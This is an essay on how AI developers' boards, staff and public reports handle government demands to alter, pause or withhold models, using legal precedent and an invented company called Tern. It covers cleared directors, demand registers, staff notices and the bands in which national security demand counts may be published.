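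A model's behavior and who can use it are about as central to an AI developer as food safety is to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker. A board therefore takes a legal risk if it has no way of hearing about government demands to change or withhold a model. The duty is modest, though. Judges ask whether directors tried to set up a system, not how well it worked, and the court in *Caremark* accepted that directors can't know every detail. Directors needn't hear about each demand for one user's address, but they should know who handles such demands and under what rules.

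In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers must deal with warning signs in their own areas or report them to someone more senior. Stockholders had accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as "not in my area".

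Officers are liable only if they act in bad faith. The court eventually dismissed the McDonald's stockholders' claims against the directors in its *Opinion Dismissing Claims Against Director Defendants* (2023). It also dismissed their claim against Fairhurst, in an *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, because they had not first asked the board to sue him. The ruling is probably more useful as guidance for careful officers than as a deterrent.

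Federal secrecy law overrides these state rules. A director can't use the Delaware statute to obtain a classified file that the government has barred them from seeing, and an officer who obeys a valid gag order isn't acting in bad faith. But secrecy law excuses silence only about the facts it protects. If a chief executive agrees to an informal request to pause research, and nothing the officials said was classified or covered by a confidentiality agreement, no law stops the chief executive from telling the board. Hiding the pause from directors would be hard to reconcile with the McDonald's ruling, particularly if the company's future depended on that research.

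### Exclusion resolutions

*§ 117.7 Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor to list everyone who can influence its management or its classified contracts, normally including the directors, in addition to the senior manager and security officials who must hold clearances. To exclude a director whom the agency doesn't require to be cleared, the board adopts an exclusion resolution and sends the agency a copy.

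In the resolution, the board declares that the director will not need or have access to classified information, and that the director's position would not let them "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts". The second claim is awkward because directors set policy and could vote to end a contract. Officials presumably accept that one excluded director among several can't do much alone. A board that excludes most of its members should ask the agency in writing what the excluded directors may still vote on. Otherwise those directors may assume they have no say, and the few with clearances will end up controlling the classified business.

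A resolution can exclude a director from Top Secret material but not Secret material. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets a board temporarily exclude a new chief executive who is waiting for a clearance, if a cleared employee can take over the related security duties. The wording for temporary exclusions omits the declaration about influence, so the new chief executive can run the company in the meantime.

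A company can't solve the problem by getting everyone cleared, because it must request as few clearances as the work allows, and even a cleared director needs an accepted reason to see each secret. Excluded directors do get one regular report, on the company's security self-inspection. Every year, the senior official in charge must certify that the other people on the list have heard the results. But the inspection covers only how well the company protects secrets, so the company could pass even if its customer broke every limit on using the model.

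### How foreign-owned contractors oversee secret work

The US government already has rules for companies that do classified work their owners may not see. For example, the British arms maker BAE Systems can't freely inspect the classified projects of a large American contractor it owns.

The arrangement depends on how much power the foreign owner has. An investor with a board seat but no control may be acceptable if the company adds at least one cleared outside director. An owner that controls the company may keep a minority of the board seats and a direct say in the business, but gets no unauthorized access to secrets. Under the strictest arrangements, cleared Americans vote the foreign owner's shares and run the company. The owner may keep a veto over major steps such as a merger, a sale or a bankruptcy filing.

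All these arrangements require a government security committee, a permanent board committee of directors with security clearances. Its outside directors must be US citizens living in the country, with no earlier ties to the company or its owner. The company's security officer advises the committee, and management needs the chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. Government officials meet the committee at least once a year, and the chair sends them an annual report that must include any breaches.

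The committee protects the government's secrets from the parent company. Its members have no duty to check that a customer uses the product as the parent promised the public. An American AI developer could set up a similar committee to check this, made up of independent directors with security clearances who report each year to the rest of the board.

### A board of seven with two cleared members

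Suppose Tern, the invented AI company from the earlier examples, has seven directors. Two outside directors hold clearances and form a committee on classified work, and the board has excluded the other five from that work. In March 2027 an intelligence agency that already uses Tern's model asks for a version that refuses fewer requests. Tern's contract lets it say no.

Tern and the agency agreed before the work began that the five excluded directors could be told five basic facts about any such request, unless the agency objected to a particular one.

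| Fact | What the five hear | Why the agency might object |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An agency wants a changed model | The request itself is classified |
| Category | The change affects which requests the model refuses | The description would reveal a mission |
| Cost | $3 million, and six engineers for four months | The sum would show the size of a secret program |
| Legal basis | A contract clause that lets Tern decline | The clause is classified |
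| End date | Tern withdraws the version on September 30 unless it renews its approval | The date would reveal when an operation ends |

With these facts, the five can ask which projects will lose the six engineers and what happens if Tern declines. They can't tell whether the changed model is acceptable, because that depends on what the agency wants it to do.

All seven directors vote on whether Tern does classified work, how much it spends, what limits it sets and what it tells the public. The two cleared directors decide whether the new version stays within those limits. They read the list of requests that the model must still refuse and question Tern's cleared safety researchers. All seven can also vote to end the contract. Tern had the agency confirm this power in writing before the board excluded anyone.

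Suppose one cleared director thinks the list of refusals is too short and the other thinks it is fine. A split vote on a committee of two is not approval, so under Tern's rules the new version does not ship. The two directors tell the other five that they disagree and give whatever reasons the agency's reviewers have confirmed are unclassified.

The five can ask the agency to clear a third director, offer it a narrower change, or turn the request down. They shouldn't break the tie by guessing which colleague has read the secret documents correctly. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report, but directors who ignored an open split would struggle to claim that protection. If the demand were compulsory, a tie could not delay it, and the general counsel would have to comply by the deadline or go to court.

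The agency may find this slow and take its business to another developer. Tern's board should understand and accept that risk when it adopts the rule.

At least one of the two cleared directors should come from outside the intelligence world. Former officials are the easiest to clear and understand the work best, which may be one reason OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. But they may also share the agency's assumptions. Telling either director about a gagged FBI letter or a British notice requires separate permission, even though both are cleared.

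### Nonprofit parents and trusts

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a layer of oversight above the company's board. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that sells the models. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

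Because the government clears parents and subsidiaries separately, a clearance for an OpenAI subsidiary gives the foundation no access. The agency might require the foundation to be cleared too, at the subsidiary's level or higher, or it might let the foundation be excluded. Exclusion would be an odd fit because it requires a declaration that the foundation can't adversely affect the company's practices on classified contracts, yet one of the foundation's committees can stop a release. It would be better to clear that committee's chair and one other member, who could give their colleagues the same five facts that Tern's excluded directors hear.

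As Anthropic described it in 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees aren't directors, so they don't have a director's right to inspect records. They can choose good directors without knowing the details of a secret contract, but they need to know whether the directors they chose can examine the classified work. Anthropic could probably tell them that without revealing any secrets.

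Security clearances also give officials some influence over whom the trust picks as directors. If the government refuses to clear a director whom the trustees picked to watch over safety, that director can still vote but can't examine the classified work. The trustees could respond by picking only people the government is likely to approve.

### A register of demands

Directors who hear about demands one at a time depend on whoever decides what to mention. A register listing every demand and the company's response lets them look for patterns and see whether anyone followed up.

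Written records can also protect directors. At Blue Bell, the minutes showed no sign that managers had passed the warnings on to the board, and the court counted that against the directors. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* notes that the McDonald's directors, by contrast, had minutes recording their efforts to fix the problems.

Tern's own record of the NSA's request to stop its research on digital signatures runs to a page. The register needs only a summary.

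| Field | Tern's entry | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | 14; April 5, 2027 | All directors |
| Kind of demand | Informal request to stop research | All directors |
| Legal basis | None | All directors |
| Reason for secrecy | The NSA's detailed reasons are classified; the request is not | All directors |
| Classified details | Kept in storage that the NSA has approved | Cleared people with a need-to-know |
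| Decision | The chief executive paused new experiments | All directors |
| Legal advice | Tern may refuse | All directors, but not outside auditors |
| Expiry date | May 5, 2027 | All directors |
| Outcome | Blank until the pause ends | All directors |

The general counsel keeps the register. Gagged demands go on a separate sealed list, because an entry reading "one national security letter" would break the gag. The sealed list needs its own numbering; otherwise, a director who saw entries 13 and 15 on the register could guess that number 14 was a secret order. The law lets companies publish the number of national security demands they receive in broad ranges, so the general counsel can also give the board those ranges.

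Tern can't simply let a legal ban lapse, so the expiry date for a ban is instead the date on which Tern will ask officials or a court to lift it.

Once a year, the board goes through the open entries, and an outside lawyer reads the sealed list. The lawyer must have a security clearance and a need to know to read classified entries, and the minister's permission to read British notices. For each gag order, the lawyer advises whether the law still requires silence and whether Tern should ask a court to review the order. The lawyer then tells the board that the review is complete, without saying what was on the list.

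Directors can test whether the register is complete by, for example, picking ten delayed releases and asking the general counsel to match each one to an entry or explain the delay some other way. If a question touches on records demands, the general counsel should decline to answer even when no demand exists, because declining only when there is one would reveal it.

The register also lists officials' concerns in one place, which makes it a target for theft, so Tern should keep technical findings out of it.

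### Turner's framework for Google

Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who criticized the company's Pentagon contract, posted that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", Fortune reported. As part of that effort, he proposed a way to review such contracts. By his account, senior policy staff did not evaluate the proposal before Google signed. He then left the company and published a version that any AI developer could use, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

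Turner's framework would bar a company from supplying AI for systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. It would also bar using the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless they were already individually identified subjects of an investigation.

A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against these limits. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work on government contracts, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer. Two or three would hold Top Secret clearances, but Turner wanted most members to be without clearances so that classification would not constrain the whole group.

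The body would have ten business days to review a risky contract before it was signed, and could extend that by another ten. If the body missed the deadline, the contract could go ahead. The review period would start only when the body confirmed that it had all the documents, so disorganized paperwork could still cause a longer delay.

The body could not block a contract, but removing the systems that monitor for violations would require its approval. If it found that a contract broke the limits, only the chief scientist or chief executive could overrule it, and they would have to explain why in writing. All the company's AI employees would receive a yearly report with the number of overrides and the rank of the person who made them. An employee assigned to a government project could also ask whether leaders had overruled a finding about it. If they had, the company could not require the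 employee to keep working on the project.

Turner also tried to keep secrecy from weakening the review. The company could not use classification to withhold a contract's existence, general category, agency or stated purpose from the body. Cleared members would give their colleagues unclassified summaries of what they saw. If the others doubted a summary, they could vote to have a second cleared person review the work and write another.

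The second summary is a good idea, and Tern's board could use it when its two cleared directors disagree. But the framework is too confident about the law. It assumes that the government can't classify a cleared member's summary because the summary is the company's own work. A conclusion drawn from classified documents can reveal what is in them, and the member's nondisclosure agreement still applies. The framework would also require the member to keep reporting concerns while lawyers disputed whether the report was classified, unless an outside lawyer confirmed a credible legal risk. It would be safer for the member to stop reporting first and then ask the agency.

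Turner also expects that having a lawyer at every meeting will make the body's discussions privileged, which would keep them out of court. Courts generally protect requests for legal advice, but a lawyer's attendance doesn't turn a business or ethical debate into one. A company that later disclosed selected findings to defend itself might have to disclose others too.

The framework's process for taking findings to the board is weak. The body could send a finding to a board committee only if six of its seven members still supported it after hearing management's explanation. A finding about targeting would need five. The committee would not have to act on either. Turner writes that he included this step partly as a concession to offer in negotiations. If it were dropped, directors might learn of an override only if an employee passed them the yearly report. A company adopting the framework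 could report every override to the board without delaying the contract, which can proceed in the meantime.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a much stronger body for a government-run AI project, a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions. Turner was writing for executives who could refuse, and they were more likely to accept an advisory body. Even so, an agency may prefer a developer that asks fewer questions.

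The framework also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who would appoint the body's members and could remove them. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left the company in August 2026. Turner had planned for such a departure by passing the chief scientist's powers to the body's chair, but a new chief executive could still dissolve the body with 30 days' notice to staff. The framework covers only the supply of AI to governments, so a company would still need the register for requests to delay a release or stop research.

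### What outside auditors could check

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of the companies that signed the White House accord in September had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so it is not yet clear whether the audits will cover government demands.

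An auditor without a security clearance could check much of the system. They could confirm that the open register names a legal basis and a decision-maker for each demand, and that expired restrictions are no longer applied. They could also compare the exclusion resolutions with the current list of directors, and check that the cleared directors met and reported on schedule. In a drill, someone could phone a junior engineer with a made-up request from a fictitious agency, and the auditor could time how long the request took to reach the general counsel.

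The auditor could not see the sealed list unless the officials or judges responsible for each gag order agreed. The auditor would need a clearance and the agency's agreement to examine a classified contract, so the agency could influence who checks its own requests.

The accord has a similar weakness, because the government that makes the demands also oversees the standards. Officials have little reason to make auditors count their informal requests. A company can instruct its auditor to count them and report the results directly to the board. If the auditor also reports to the White House, the company should not give the auditor its legal advice on contesting demands, because officials could then read its arguments before it makes them.

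## Deciding what to tell staff

No US law gives employees of a private company a general right to hear about government demands on their employer. If no secrecy rule applies, a chief executive who agrees to pause a project may tell staff everything, some of it or nothing, as long as anything the executive says is true.

### What staff are entitled to know

A few US laws require employers to tell workers particular facts, and one of them concerns a government demand. California employers must post a notice within 72 hours of learning that an immigration agency will inspect their employment records, unless federal law requires otherwise. The federal government sued to block that rule, but an appeals court left it in force in 2019. Legislators can evidently give workers a right to hear about an official demand, but they haven't done so for demands about models, research or user records.

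Engineers who must carry out an order usually hear about it because the company can't comply without them. The gag on national security letters allows the company to tell them but doesn't require it to. People who lose access under an order also find out, as Anthropic's foreign employees did in June 2026. A company that restricts people by nationality and can't cite a legal order risks a discrimination claim, so it has its own reasons to explain the restriction.

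Staff have a firmer right to talk to each other. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Foreign employees who talk about losing a tool they need for their jobs are clearly discussing working conditions. Staff who object to what a customer does with a model have a weaker claim, because the act doesn't protect every disagreement with the employer's business. A demand to be excused from military projects falls in between. The act excludes supervisors, who at an AI developer might include a senior researcher running a team, and it doesn't permit anyone to reveal classified information or break a gag.

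British and EU laws go further, but they mostly give the information to representatives and not to each employee.

| Law | Who receives the information | What it covers | When the employer may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US layoff notice law | Affected workers or their union | Mass layoffs and site closings, normally 60 days ahead | It may shorten the notice after a sudden event, but must briefly explain why |
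| US labor law | A union that represents the staff | What the union needs for bargaining | Some confidential information, after trying to reach a compromise |
| EU directive of 2002 and UK regulations of 2004 | Employee representatives | The state of the business, threats to jobs, and major changes to how people work | Disclosure would seriously harm the business, judged objectively |
| UK union law of 1992 | A recognized union | What the union needs for bargaining | National security, a legal ban on disclosure, or information received in confidence, among other grounds |

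The UK regulations apply to employers with at least 50 employees, and normally 2% of the staff must ask before the employer has to negotiate an arrangement. Even with an arrangement in place, a pause that moved a dozen researchers to other work would hardly count as a major change. Converting a whole research division to classified work probably would, and staff representatives could then ask about it before it happened.

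Google DeepMind's London staff are seeking union recognition. In May 2026 they asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). On November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the official body that settles such disputes, to find that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*). Google DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents and had acted in good faith. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that the union would represent 1,200 staff and expected a vote soon.

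A win would be of limited help with secret contracts. When the committee orders an employer to recognize a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. The union's right to information covers only the same subjects. Even if Google agreed to bargain over military work, the 1992 law would let it withhold anything whose disclosure would harm national security.

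### How OpenAI and Google told their staff

On a Wednesday in June 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff at a question-and-answer session that the company would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, The Information reported. He presented the limited release as the best route to a wide one. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI announced this publicly on Friday, June 26, so the staff seem to have heard first.

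Google's staff had some warning that the company wanted more government work. At a January town hall, an executive told DeepMind employees that Google was "leaning more" into national security, according to Business Insider reporting cited by TechSpot. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he was comfortable with that. But many people learned about the specific negotiations over classified use from the press.

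On April 27, hundreds of employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse all classified work. The number of signatories rose from more than 560 in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) to more than 600 in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Two-fifths of them worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud business. About a third withheld their names, which The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* attributes to fear of retaliation.

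The letter was as much about what employees could know as about weapons. Unless Google turned down classified work, the employees wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its current defense contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google could disclose the existence and purpose of most contracts, but that wouldn't satisfy the main complaint, because an employee who has read the contract still can't see what a military analyst types into the model.

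Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared around noon Washington time that Monday. A source told Bloomberg that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had proposed a review process for such contracts, says Google never announced the deal internally and that he learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight.

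The next day Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff in a memo that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He cited earlier classified work on cybersecurity and on translation for diplomats, and noted that governments could already run freely available AI models on their own systems. His wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons closely followed the contract's reported terms.

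In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous DeepMind researcher said that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the contract, that many colleagues still didn't know about it, and that some hadn't heard of the protest letter either. This is one person's account, though none of the passages the Financial Times quoted from the memo names the contract.

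Google has acknowledged the deal publicly. It confirmed the amended contract to Bloomberg on the day of the memo, and the Pentagon announced it that week, as AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) later reported. Another spokesperson, Jenn Crider, said Google was proud to join other leading AI companies in supporting national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. Biddle (2026) may be referring to this public confirmation when he writes, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that Google "announced" the contract in April.

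That makes secrecy a poor explanation for the memo. If Google could confirm the contract to a reporter, it could have mentioned it in a sentence to the people who built the model. Management may have chosen not to because it thought staff would read the news anyway, or that a notice would strengthen the protest. OpenAI had an easier task because a two-week delay is much less divisive than military work. But Altman's approach shows that a brief statement is enough to tell staff what their company has agreed to.

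### Reasons to tell

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using less energy to run the electricity grid. She knew "nothing" then about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). When she later asked to discuss it in a team meeting, a senior manager refused. She stopped work after the Pentagon deal and formally resigned in October 2026.

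Her case illustrates the argument from consent. People accept a job partly because of what they think their work is for, and they can't reconsider if the employer conceals a change. The argument is strong when the purpose of the work changes, such as when a civilian research team is moved to military work. It is much weaker when a government demands one user's records, because anyone who runs a large online service should expect such demands. Almost everyone at an AI developer contributes to a general-purpose model, so asking each of them to consent to each use would be unworkable. A company can instead tell candidates which kinds of government work it accepts, and tell staff when that list changes.

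The Google letter makes a related argument, that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). An engineer who cares about the outcome will want the chance to refuse before the harm occurs. That holds even if, as a manager could argue, the person who signs a contract is responsible for it and an engineer who doesn't know about a harmful use isn't to blame.

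Telling staff about a demand is of limited use if they can't act on what they learn. The London staff want a right to refuse projects, and Turner's framework offers a narrower one. Without either, an employee who objects can only argue or leave. Employees who left Google were still bound by lifetime agreements not to disparage the company, but Breese reports that in November 2026 an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former workers who criticize it.

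Safety staff have the most practical claim to be told. Suppose engineers retrain a model for an agency but tell the safety team that the goal is to reduce unnecessary refusals for doctors. The team will test medical questions and may never try the requests that the agency cares about. Its report will then describe the wrong risk, and AI agents that use the report to plan later tests will repeat the mistake. The team needs to know what changed in the model much more than who asked for the change, and a company can often disclose the change even when it has to keep the requester secret.

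### Reasons to hold back

It is sensible to assume that anything sent to a thousand employees will reach a reporter. Two people told The Information what Altman had said to OpenAI's staff, which did little harm because OpenAI was about to publish the news. By contrast, the talks over encryption research that VandeHei described stayed private for months. Probably fewer people knew about them, and those who did could see the danger of talking. Two cases can't show how likely a leak is.

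The risk of a leak is a good reason to leave technical findings out of a notice to staff, but not to hide the existence of a request that nobody has asked the company to keep private, since a leak would reveal only what the company was free to publish.

The danger to investigations is more serious, partly because the suspect may work at the company. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. If an employer in such a case told the whole team that the FBI had asked for someone's files, the suspect could wipe a laptop or leave the country.

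Managers may also fear that the government will punish the company if its staff protest, which is reasonable given the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Officials may also share less with a company that repeats what it hears. But these arguments can justify hiding almost anything, and they most protect the officials who behave worst. A company that stays quiet out of fear should at least record that reason, so that its board doesn't mistake the silence for a legal duty.

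Knowing a secret can be a burden too. Nicholas Merrill, who fought the FBI's 2004 letter, wrote anonymously in the Washington Post in 2007 that he had to hide the case from colleagues, family and friends, and couldn't tell his girlfriend where he was going when he met his lawyers. An employee on a work visa has more to fear from an accidental disclosure than a citizen does. So a manager who tells more staff under a gag isn't necessarily doing them a favor, and should ask whether each person could do anything useful with the information.

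The balance differs by job.

| Role | Best reason to tell them | Best reason not to | What they should normally hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who must stop or change the work | They can't comply otherwise | A gag may bind them for years | The instruction, and the reason if the law allows |
| Safety testers | False information spoils their tests | They may not need to know who asked | Every change to the model or to the tests |
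| Engineers whose earlier work the government uses | They may object to the new purpose | There are too many of them to keep a secret | Which kinds of government work the company does |
| Sales and support staff | They will repeat what they believe to customers | A slip goes straight to outsiders | A short, true answer that they may give |
| Staff who lose access | They need other work, and perhaps legal advice | The order may contain secret details | The order's effect on them, and its legal basis if the law allows |
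| Anyone an investigation may concern | They may need a lawyer | They could destroy evidence | Nothing, until investigators or a court allow it |

### A request to stop Project Heron

Suppose Tern, the invented AI company from the earlier examples, has a project called Heron that trains a model to find flaws in the software that controls water pumps. On Monday, June 7, 2027, an official at the Department of Homeland Security phones and asks Tern to pause Heron for 60 days. Two days later the official confirms by letter that the request is voluntary. The chief executive agrees to pause it until August 6, because water companies need time to repair the flaws Heron has already found.

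Eleven researchers work on Heron, and they have to stop at once, so their manager tells them in person before anyone else hears. Two safety testers who use Heron's tools to check new models before release need to know whether they may keep using them. A saleswoman has promised a water company a report in July. A recruiter is about to offer a job on the project to a researcher in Toronto, who would sell an apartment to take it. The recruiter would not be on a list of people who work on Heron, but could do the most damage if not told.

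If nothing binds Tern to silence, it can send all its staff this notice:

> On June 7 the Department of Homeland Security asked us to pause Heron, our research on flaws in pump-control software. No law requires us to agree. The chief executive agreed to pause until August 6 so that water companies can repair the flaws we have found. Safety testing with Heron's tools continues. You can discuss the pause with anyone, but we ask you not to share the flaws themselves. If you think this was the wrong decision, you can tell the head of research or come to Thursday's meeting.

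The notice names the agency because Tern has no legal reason to leave it out. It also states that the chief executive made the decision, so staff don't blame the government for it. Tern sends the notice after the team has heard and the recruiter has called Toronto.

Now suppose that the department's reasons are classified, but it has confirmed that its request is not. Tern's notice might read:

> On June 7 the Department of Homeland Security asked us to pause Heron. The request is voluntary, and the chief executive agreed to pause until August 6. The department's detailed reasons are classified. Two cleared colleagues have read them and advised the chief executive, but they can't discuss them with the rest of us. Safety testing with Heron's tools continues. The department has confirmed that this notice contains nothing classified. Please don't ask cleared colleagues to confirm a guess.

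The last sentence protects the two people who know. Even a friendly question from a colleague can do harm, because a cleared person who denies three wrong guesses and goes quiet at the fourth has revealed the answer. Staff also learn that somebody at Tern examined the reasons, which is better than taking the department's word for everything. If neither colleague was persuaded, Tern shouldn't mention their advice in a way that suggests they were.

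In the hardest version, the order comes from Britain. Suppose Tern has a London subsidiary that runs Heron, and a minister gives it a national security notice requiring it to stop. Until the minister permits more, Tern can only instruct the team to stop. The other staff receive this:

> Heron has stopped, and the team will move to other work this week. We stop some projects without giving a reason, and this is one of them. Nobody will lose pay because of the change. Heron's tools are no longer available for safety testing, so our release checks do not currently cover pump-control software. The head of safety is looking for a replacement.

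Everything in this notice is true, and it informs the safety testers of the gap that matters to them. It avoids the phrase "we can't say why", which would all but reveal a legal ban. When asked directly, managers give the same answer they would give about any unexplained project: "We don't discuss the reasons, and you shouldn't read anything into that."

That answer is honest only if Tern does stop other projects without explanation. If it stopped nine that way last year, eight of them for commercial reasons, a reader could suspect a government order behind any one of them but would have little reason to believe it. If Heron were the only unexplained stop, the same notice would come close to revealing the order. So Tern has to withhold some harmless reasons to protect the occasional secret one, and its staff lose explanations they could lawfully have had. A company should limit this habit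 to the few kinds of work where a gag is likely. Its lawyer should also ask the minister's officials to approve the notice's wording before anyone sends it.

### False explanations

The gag laws described so far forbid disclosure but do not require anyone to lie. Managers may still be tempted to invent a reason, such as a budget cut, to avoid the questions that would follow if they declined to give one.

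British employment law treats silence and deception differently. In *Rawlinson v Brightside Group* (2017), a company dismissed its senior lawyer over his performance but told him that it was reorganizing its legal work, apparently to spare his feelings. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer has no broad duty to volunteer information, but that any explanation it chooses to give must be in good faith. It found that the company had broken the lawyer's contract by deliberately misleading him.

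American employees usually also have to prove that they relied on the false statement and lost something as a result. The researcher in Toronto might be able to prove both. If Tern is in California and its recruiter knowingly says that Heron is growing when it has stopped, state law allows the researcher to recover double damages for moving because of the lie. Employees who sell shares back to the company after hearing a false story about a delayed product may also have a claim for fraud.

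A true statement can mislead as badly as a false one. "We are changing our priorities" is accurate after almost any pause, but a manager who says it so that staff will think the pause was Tern's own idea has deceived them. Courts can treat a half-truth like this as a false statement.

People who hear a false explanation will also pass it on in good faith. The saleswoman tells the water company that Heron ran out of money, and the water company cancels its repairs because it assumes the research found nothing urgent. A safety tester copies the budget story into a report that a regulator later reads. By then several people who never knew about the demand have made untrue statements, and the general counsel may be unable to correct them without revealing the demand.

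The Defense Department's rules for its most closely guarded programs, however, allow officials to approve a cover story. If an agency proposes one, Tern's lawyer should get the approval in writing and ask whether Tern could say nothing instead. The approval deals with the department's own security rules and doesn't clearly protect Tern from a claim by an employee or customer harmed by relying on the story. Tern should refuse any version that a safety tester would use to decide what to test.

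Tern's general counsel keeps a copy of every notice sent to staff without an explanation, along with the sealed record of the order that led to it. If the ban on disclosure ends, Tern can give the same staff the reason without retracting anything it told them.

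## Reporting to the public and to investors

A company can speak more freely to its staff than to the public. Congress has specified which numbers it may publish about some secret demands, and a company that misleads anyone who buys its shares is punishable under securities law.

### Reporting bands

US companies may publish how many national security letters and surveillance orders they receive, but only in ranges. Congress set these ranges in 2015, in section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. They cover national security letters and any order or directive under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), including those under Section 702. Companies have four reporting options, according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

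| Option | How often | What the company counts separately | Lowest band | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice a year | Letters, FISA demands for content, and FISA demands for other records, partly split by legal power | 0–999 | Letters: the last 180 days. FISA: 180 days that ended at least 180 days ago |
| 2 | Twice a year | The same three groups, without the further split | 0–499 | As in option 1 |
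| 3 | Twice a year | Nothing; there is one total | 0–249 | The last 180 days |
| 4 | Once a year | Nothing; there is one total | 0–99 | A year that ended at least a year ago |

The company can also publish how many accounts the demands targeted, in bands of the same width. Under options 1 and 2, it must wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product. If a developer received the first order for a new chatbot in January 2027, it would have to leave that order out of its reports until July 2028.

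The lowest band in every option starts at zero, so readers learn almost nothing from a small company's figures. Suppose Tern, the invented AI company from the earlier examples, receives no demands in the first half of 2027, while a rival, Plover, receives 240. Under option 3, both publish "0–249". Ten more demands would move Plover into the next band, "250–499".

The number of accounts might reveal the difference sooner. If Plover's 240 demands named 900 accounts, its second line would read "750–999" and Tern's would read "0–249". Option 4 would also distinguish the two companies. If Plover received no more demands in 2027, it would report 200–299 for the year and Tern would report 0–99, but neither could publish until the end of 2028.

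### What the companies publish

OpenAI uses option 3. For July to December 2025, it reported 0–249 national security demands affecting 0–249 accounts. The bands don't apply to ordinary legal process, so OpenAI gives exact figures for those requests: 224 for records such as names and payment details, 75 for what users typed or uploaded, and 10 emergency requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620, 146 and 28 for the first half of 2026. Requests for users' content nearly doubled between the two periods, and the other two kinds nearly tripled.

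Anthropic uses option 4. In its report on the second half of 2025, it listed 20 requests for account records and two for content. It also reported 0–99 national security demands targeting 0–99 accounts, but because of option 4's one-year delay, those figures are for 2024, when Anthropic was a much smaller company.

Google, which uses option 2, reported 0–499 FISA demands for content in the second half of 2023, covering 118,000–118,499 accounts. That averages at least 236 accounts per demand, probably because one Section 702 directive can cover many people. Even in bands, the figures reveal a fair amount about a company of Google's size. But Google doesn't split them by product, so outsiders can't tell how many demands concern its chatbot. Apple reported similar numbers for the first half of 2025, with 500–999 demands for content covering 75,500–75,999 accounts.

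Some of Google's bands for national security letters start above zero. When the FBI lifted the gag on one letter from the second half of 2015, Google changed the band for that period from 0–499 to 1–499, as SecurityWeek noted. Google's table now gives 12–499, presumably because more gags have ended. The FBI released one letter seven months after sending it, but took 13 years to release another.

None of these reports counts requests to change, delay or withhold a model. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in the same half-year as those 620 records requests, after what Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention*, called the second such intervention in two weeks. OpenAI's count leaves out that intervention. It also leaves out the pre-release government tests that, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*,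 OpenAI executive George Osborne promised that June. Anthropic updated its transparency hub about three weeks after Commerce lifted the ban on its models, but the hub's section on legal requests still covers only data.

Both companies had announced the restrictions separately, so they weren't hiding them. But companies choose when to make announcements. When a count is published twice a year, somebody has to decide each time whether the number is right.

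The bands apply only to national security letters and FISA demands, so Tern can give an exact number for informal requests that no other secrecy rule covers. Its report for the first half of 2027 might include this:

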